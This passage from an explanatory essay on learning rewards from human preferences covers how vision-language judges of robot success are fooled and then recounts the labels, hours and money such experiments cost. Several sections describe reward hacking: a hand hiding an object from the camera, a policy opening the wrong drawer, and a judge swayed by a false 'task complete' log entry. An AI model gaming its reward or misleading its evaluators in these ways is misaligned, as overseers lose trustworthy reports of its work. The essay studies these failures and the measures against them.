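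- *Nearness.* *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that models gave partial credit when an object was close to its target or lined up with it but the task was unfinished. They also misjudged objects that the camera showed only in part.
- *Completion.* In *RoboReward* (2026), a model designed for robotics gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was supposed to put it on.
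- *Claims of success.* *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly saw that a robot's right arm had never taken a pen. It reversed its verdict when the researchers added a false log entry saying that the task was complete.

Training on such a judge can fail completely. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot was trained to assemble a nut using a vision model's judgments as its reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. Because a fixed vision model is both the evaluator and the reward model, hacking the reward means fooling the evaluator, and no separate evaluator can penalize the behaviour.

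In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 of these judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The best judge scored 0.77 on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges were fairly reliable when seeing which object had moved was enough to decide, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact. They tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous, and longer reasoning didn't remove this bias. Judges trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than almost all the general-purpose ones.

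A judge's accuracy before a policy is trained may also be a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) found that a robot policy can improve to fail less often, while its remaining failures are harder for a fixed visual judge to detect.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, give the most detailed account of how this happens. They trained a robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, with rewards from Robometer, a model that scores robot videos. Before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but most of those failures were attempts that got almost nowhere. When the robot had opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

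Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real arm. Each row of the table covers 120 trials:

| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's own check that the task was complete | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer improved the success rate but almost tripled the rate of wrong-drawer errors. With so few trials, the gap between Robometer and the simulator's check could be anywhere from 4 to 25 percentage points, but the larger experiments in simulation showed the same pattern.

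The explanation matches the invented example of the hand. Luo and colleagues found that an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer didn't have to score higher than success, only higher than the many attempts that achieved nothing. Successes and wrong drawers both did, so both became more common. Someone who checked only the success rate would have seen steady progress. The two cases differ because the drawer was in plain view and a person would have noticed the mistake, whereas the hand hid the evidence.

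### Making the evaluator harder to fool

According to OpenAI, the white lines, added as depth cues, fixed the problem with the hand and took no extra evaluator time. But the team could add them only after noticing that the hand wasn't grasping anything, and depth cues don't help when an agent fools the evaluator in other ways.

A second camera makes blocking harder, but perhaps by less than one would expect. In the invented example, if a random hand blocks each camera in 20 per cent of clips, independently of the others, it blocks two cameras in 4 per cent, which is still twice as often as it grasps the object. With a third camera, the figure falls to 0.8 per cent, and grasping becomes the more common way to look successful. Each extra view also takes the evaluator longer to watch. Zooming in adds less viewing time. When Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the images to the area that decided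 the outcome, the best judge's balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, and the score on contact-heavy assembly rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

An evaluator can press "can't tell" only if they realise that they can't see enough. A person who believes the hand is holding the object will choose that clip. Christiano and colleagues also told their Atari contractors to avoid the answer unless they were truly confused. If evaluators used it for every clip in which the hand covered the object, the software would discard those comparisons, including the ones with real grasps. In the invented example, this would leave 61 per cent of the pairs, all of them between two visible failures, so the reward model would learn nothing about grasping.

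The contractors' instructions for the Pendulum task contain a better rule. If one pole is visible and still upright and the other is out of view, the visible one wins. Under a similar rule for the hand, a hand visibly holding the object would beat a hand that hides it. This would give the agent a reason to keep the object in sight. It could also lead to overjustification, with the agent putting more effort into displaying the object than into using it.

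If the learning algorithm knew what the evaluator could see and believed, it could correct for the evaluator's errors. In small examples, this let Lang and colleagues' agents find the best policy in three out of four cases. But it can't recover information that the comparisons never contained. In the robot hand example, the answers determine only the average of the values of a grasp and a blocked view, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each is. A reward that gives blocking a very high value and grasping a very low one can fit the answers just as well. The method also requires knowing the evaluator's beliefs, which differ from person to person and which nobody knows precisely.

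A force sensor can detect whether the fingers are pressing on something, and a simulator can report contact directly. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that four of their 14 sources include force or sound recordings, which their tests did not use, so it is unclear how much these would help a judge. Using a sensor as the reward means going back to writing a formula, and an agent can exploit that too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It earned reward for the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the block over instead of stacking it.

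Luo and colleagues kept the learned reward but added a check. They scored each attempt again on computer-generated images in which every object the instruction didn't mention was back in its starting position. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no credit, which removed the problem without any new labels. This works only if the software can redraw the scene. In a simulation, a similar check for the hand would show the evaluator the clip with the hand removed, so that an object the hand had really lifted would appear to hang in the air.

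Physical checks may be most useful for testing the evaluator. Luo and colleagues' rule needs only attempts by the untrained policy, sorted by their true outcomes. On a second task, stacking cubes, they used it to predict which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. The same test could have been run on the hand by taking the first few hundred clips of random movement and viewing the approved ones from another angle. With the invented numbers, this would have shown before training began that ten of every eleven approved clips were fakes. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* suggests repeating such tests on the failures of the improved policy, and reporting how common those failures are as well as how many the judge misses.

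## Counting the labels, hours and money

Extra camera views and checks on the evaluator take human time, which the reward model was meant to save. Christiano and colleagues claimed very large savings, but some of their figures are inconsistent, so the calculations are worth redoing.

### The share of experience a person reviews

Christiano and colleagues wrote in their NIPS abstract that people gave feedback on about 0.1 per cent of the agent's experience, and Leike and colleagues gave the same figure in DeepMind's post. A later version of the paper changed this to "less than 1%". The label counts support the later wording. On Atari, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 agent steps, or 0.55 per cent of the 50 million steps in a run.

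The team doesn't explain the 0.1 per cent. It may come from a mix-up of units, though this is a guess. Each agent step covers four frames, so a run of 50 million steps lasts 200 million frames, and 275,000 divided by 200 million is 0.14 per cent. The later version still gives the reduction as "roughly 3 orders of magnitude", a factor of about 1,000, but 0.55 per cent corresponds to a factor of about 180.

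For two of the behaviours that have no score, the share is higher still:

| Experiment | Comparisons | Most the evaluator could have seen | Agent's experience | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 2017 | 5,500 | 275,000 steps | 50 million steps | 0.55% |
| Atari, 2018 | 6,800 | 340,000 steps | 50 million steps | 0.68% |
| Hopper backflip | 900 | 45 minutes | About 70 hours | 1.1% |
| Enduro, staying level with other cars | About 1,300 | 65,000 steps | 4 million frames | 1.6% or 6.5% |

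The Enduro share is 1.6 per cent if "frames" means agent steps, as Christiano and colleagues sometimes use the word, and 6.5 per cent if it means frames of the game.

The share is a poor measure of human effort, because training the agent for twice as long on the same labels would halve the share without reducing the evaluators' work. It is more useful to compare the evaluators' time with the time a person would need to watch everything. At 15 steps a second, 50 million steps is about 926 hours of play, or 23 weeks of full-time work for one game, while the evaluators needed less than a day.

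### Hours at the keyboard

The contractors averaged 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. At that speed, 700 robot labels take 35 to 58 minutes and 5,500 Atari labels take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. Christiano and colleagues report 30 minutes to 5 hours per task, which fits the faster contractors. They give a lower limit of 15 minutes in their introduction, but 700 labels in 15 minutes would allow 1.3 seconds each, less than the length of a clip.

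Ibarz and colleagues assumed a slower speed of 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each. At that speed, the full 6,800 labels take about 9 hours, and the 5,500 labels of 2017 would take 7.3 hours. Two Atari clips played side by side last only 1.7 seconds, so evaluators probably spend most of the time deciding or rewatching.

The fifteen standard tasks and three new behaviours in the 2017 paper used about 47,000 human labels in total, or 63 hours of labelling at the slower speed. Repeating the standard tasks with human labels as often as the oracle runs would have taken about 190 hours, nearly five weeks for one person working full time. That is little work for two well-funded laboratories, but the team was short enough of time that one author labelled two of the robot tasks.

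Labels have to arrive while the agent trains, which is part of the difficulty. In 2018, contractors labelled new clips about every six hours, so a run of 50 million steps needed roughly 42 sessions over ten days. The labelling rate declines during training, so the first session after training began would have had about 565 comparisons, or 45 minutes of work, and the last about 58, or less than 5 minutes. Somebody therefore had to be on call day and night for ten days to do nine hours of labelling.

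The seconds per comparison also leave out some of the contractors' time. In 2017 they signed up for slots on a spreadsheet, played each Atari game for five minutes before starting, and sometimes had to wait because the server had run out of clips.

### The price of an Atari run

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of an Atari run. A virtual machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics card cost about $700 a month, and training took about a day, so the computing cost about $25. They counted 5,000 labels as roughly 5 hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

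"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" concludes from these two figures that the field was already reaching diminishing returns on reducing the number of labels. Its numbers support this. Paying someone the minimum wage to watch all 926 hours of play would cost about $6,700, and the reward model removes almost all of that cost. Halving the number of labels would then save only $18 of a $61 bill.

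Yet three of the same authors, Leike, Martic and Legg, wrote in DeepMind's post that several hundred to several thousand comparisons was too many for real-world problems. Both statements can be true if the first is about the price of an Atari run and the second is about tasks outside a simulator. But the diminishing returns depend on conditions that don't last, even for Atari.

The ratio of labelling cost to computing cost depends on the labellers' wage. Anyone can judge Pong after playing it for five minutes, but if a task needed an engineer or a doctor at $100 an hour, five hours of labelling would cost $500, twenty times as much as the computing. The ratio also depends on the price of computing. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz put the cost of a ten-hour Pong run in 2018 at about $5 on a rented eight-core machine. Five hours of minimum-wage labelling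 would cost seven times as much.

Rahtz took about two and a half hours to train an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars. He spent about an hour collecting the first 500 comparisons, half an hour training the reward model on them, and another hour training the policy while labelling continued. Labelling speed was the main bottleneck. With saved comparisons, the same training took only half an hour.

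The simulated robot's backflip took less than an hour of labelling and about 70 hours of practice, which the computer ran much faster than real time. A physical robot would have to practise in real time, and somebody would have to repair it after falls. Reducing the number of labels would help it little unless it could also learn from less practice.

Later research on learning from human preferences has tended to focus on reducing the number of labels needed, according to Zhu and colleagues. This matters more to researchers than to users, who train far fewer agents. Teaching one robot to do a backflip takes 900 labels. Comparing five methods on eight tasks, with five runs of each method per task and 700 labels per run, takes 140,000 labels, or about 187 hours at the 2018 labeling speed.

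### What demonstrations save

Ibarz and colleagues measured both labels and demonstrations in hours of human time, counting 750 labels as an hour and timing demonstrations at the speed of normal play. By this measure, they found that demonstrations typically halved the human time.

Qbert has one of the largest time savings. The demonstrations took 84 minutes to record and 1,133 labels would take 91 minutes, just under three hours in total. The resulting agent beat one trained without demonstrations on 6,800 labels, which would take nine hours. In Breakout, the demonstrations took 12 minutes to record, about as long as 145 labels would take.

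The hours are calculated from the label counts, and the synthetic oracle supplied most of the labels, so nobody timed people doing the work. The measure also counts an hour of an expert game tester's time the same as an hour of a contractor's, and leaves out the time the tester had spent learning to play. In Enduro, demonstrations made the agent worse, so the 47 minutes spent recording them were wasted.

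The value of an extra label depended on the game. In Pong, the agents reached their best play with very few oracle labels, so more would not have helped. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert, agents with demonstrations kept improving as the number of labels increased. If 3,400 more labels took about 4.5 hours, or $33 of work at the minimum wage, they were probably worth collecting in those games.

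### Eight months to make it work

The cost of a run doesn't include the cost of getting the method to work. Rahtz expected his reproduction to take three months as a side project, which he thought was a pessimistic estimate, but it took about eight. He spent about $850 on rented computers, 34 times the $25 that Christiano and colleagues reported for a run. This paid for 442 hours on machines with graphics cards and 7,700 hours of processor time. He also used 1,500 hours on his university's cluster, which the $850 does not include.

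Most of the work was debugging. Getting the method to work on his first, deliberately simple environment took four times as long as writing the initial code. He missed one bug for several months because the only sign of it was a small drop in frames processed per second. The normalisation error was similarly hard to see.

Reinforcement learning's instability added to the cost. Rahtz found that settings he trusted worked in only one run out of three, so he concluded that he had to repeat every run with different random seeds. A Pong run used 16 workers for ten hours, so testing one idea with three runs took 20 days of processor time and cost about $15.

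The slow runs also changed how he worked. In ordinary programming, trying a fix takes seconds, so trying things is quicker than thinking about them. When a run takes until the next morning, that habit can waste a week, and he made faster progress once he spent longer on each hypothesis before testing it.

A professional team would probably need less time and money than he did. He was doing the project to learn the field, spent part of the eight months on other things, and blamed some of the spending on his own clumsiness. But he was copying a method whose settings were already published, and he could check his results against a score on two of his three tasks. Somebody starting with a new behaviour would have neither advantage. Even an hour a day for eight months comes to about 240 hours, nearly fifty times the five hours of labelling in the footnote.

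### When clips have to be longer

Labels are cheap only when a person can judge the behaviour in a second or two, since judging time grows roughly in proportion to clip length. Many tasks take longer to judge. For example, a viewer who sees two seconds of a robot tidying a kitchen can't tell whether it will put the knives away.

If a task needed five-minute clips and as many comparisons as an Atari game, watching 5,500 pairs, one clip after the other, would take 55,000 minutes, or about 917 hours, and cost about $6,600 at the minimum wage. Watching an entire Atari training run in real time would take almost exactly as long, so a reward model would no longer save much human time.

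This estimate could be too high. Showing the clips side by side would halve it if people can follow both, and faster playback would reduce it further. A longer clip also contains more evidence, so the evaluator might need to make fewer comparisons.

The estimate could also be too low. At 15 steps a second, a five-minute clip has 4,500 steps, and one answer depends on the sum of their rewards. The network would need many more examples to work out which steps mattered. Evaluators would also have to remember the first clip while watching the second, and would probably make more mistakes.

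### Label counts in later work

Exploration before labelling is one way to need fewer labels. Lee, Smith and Abbeel reported in *PEBBLE* (2021) that it made each comparison substantially more useful, and it uses computing time but no human time. Lee's group later tested the algorithm on the Quadruped with 2,000 labels, all from simulated evaluators.

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes ROVED, a method built on PEBBLE. The policy and the reward model still start with random weights, but a pretrained network that matches images to text labels most of the comparisons. The network scores each frame of a clip by how well the frame fits a description such as "open the door", and ROVED labels the clip with the higher total as the preferred one.

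These answers are often wrong, so ROVED checks each one by computing the KL divergence between the answer and the reward model's prediction. For a clear preference, this is −ln p, where p is the probability the reward model gave to that answer. If p is 0.9, the divergence is 0.11, and ROVED accepts the answer. If p is 0.02, the divergence is 3.9, and ROVED treats the answer as wrong and reverses it. If p is 0.5, the divergence is 0.69, which would typically fall between the limits for accepting and reversing, and ROVED may send the pair to the oracle. The oracle can be a person or a large vision-language model, and its answers also help retrain the image-matching network.

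On tasks with a simulated robot arm, ROVED matched or beat PEBBLE with 50 to 80 per cent fewer oracle labels. When the researchers adapted the image-matching network to one task and reused it on related tasks, they saved 75 to 90 per cent of the labels in total. A similar saving in the 2017 experiments would cut the labelling time from five hours to one.

Saving labels this way can introduce errors that the label count doesn't reflect. When the image network and the reward model give the same answer, no person sees the clip. If both classified a hand blocking the camera as a successful grasp, the software would accept the error. Reversing answers is also risky, because a confidently wrong reward model would then train on its own mistakes.

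Other researchers let a vision-language model answer every comparison. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a robot arm learned from batches of 5, 10, 20 or 40 such answers. Batches of 5 gave the worst results, while the other three sizes differed little. The researchers could find this point of diminishing returns only by trying several batch sizes.

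Much recent work trains on a fixed set of recordings, so the agent never has to get from random movement to useful clips. The counts look small, and who answers varies:

| Work | What the clips show | Comparisons | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | The agent, from random behaviour onwards | 700 | Mostly contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | The agent, from random behaviour onwards | 5,500 | Contractors |
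| Lee and colleagues, Quadruped | The agent, after unsupervised exploration | 2,000 | Simulated evaluators |
| Adikari and colleagues, Cheetah | The agent, after unsupervised exploration | 300 from each of two evaluators | Programs |
| *PAWS* (2026) | Recordings from policies of varying quality | 50 or 500 | The best of those policies, in place of an expert |
| *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) | Recordings | 2,000 | A program |
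| The same work, human labels | Recordings | 100 or 200 | People |

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* uses 2,000 comparisons labeled by a program, ten to twenty times as many as the human-labeled ones it takes from earlier research. The gap suggests human labels are still scarce enough to limit experiments, whatever they cost per hour.

Agents trained on human labels can perform nearly as well as agents trained on a program's labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with a program's. Some of the human labels came from four people with no robotics background. The largest drop from using human labels, 108 to 91, was on a walking robot. These agents also learned from recordings, so the result is little evidence of how people would cope with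 the early clips of a random agent.

### Why language model counts aren't comparable

The 5,500 labels for an Atari game are not comparable to the number used to train a chatbot, because a chatbot's labels adjust a skill it already has, while the Atari labels had to help teach the game.

The label count also omits the human effort behind the starting skill. People wrote the web text that GPT-2 learned from, and played the 9,875 hours of *Bleeding Edge* that came before Jelley and colleagues' 100 or so comparisons. Counting only the comparisons greatly understates the effort of teaching pretrained agents, unless somebody has already recorded the human behaviour for another reason, as with web text.

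The work needed for one label also varies. Wen and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge one answer from a language model. At that speed, 5,500 judgements would take 275 to 917 hours, compared with about 7 hours for short Atari clips at the 2018 speed. Each Atari reward model covers one game, while a chatbot's labels are usually spread over many kinds of request, so counting labels per task would change the comparison again.

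The Qbert result is the closest to a fair comparison, because it keeps the task the same and changes only the starting point. Starting by imitating the tester reduced the number of labels needed to about a sixth, but this was only one game, and the labels came from an oracle.
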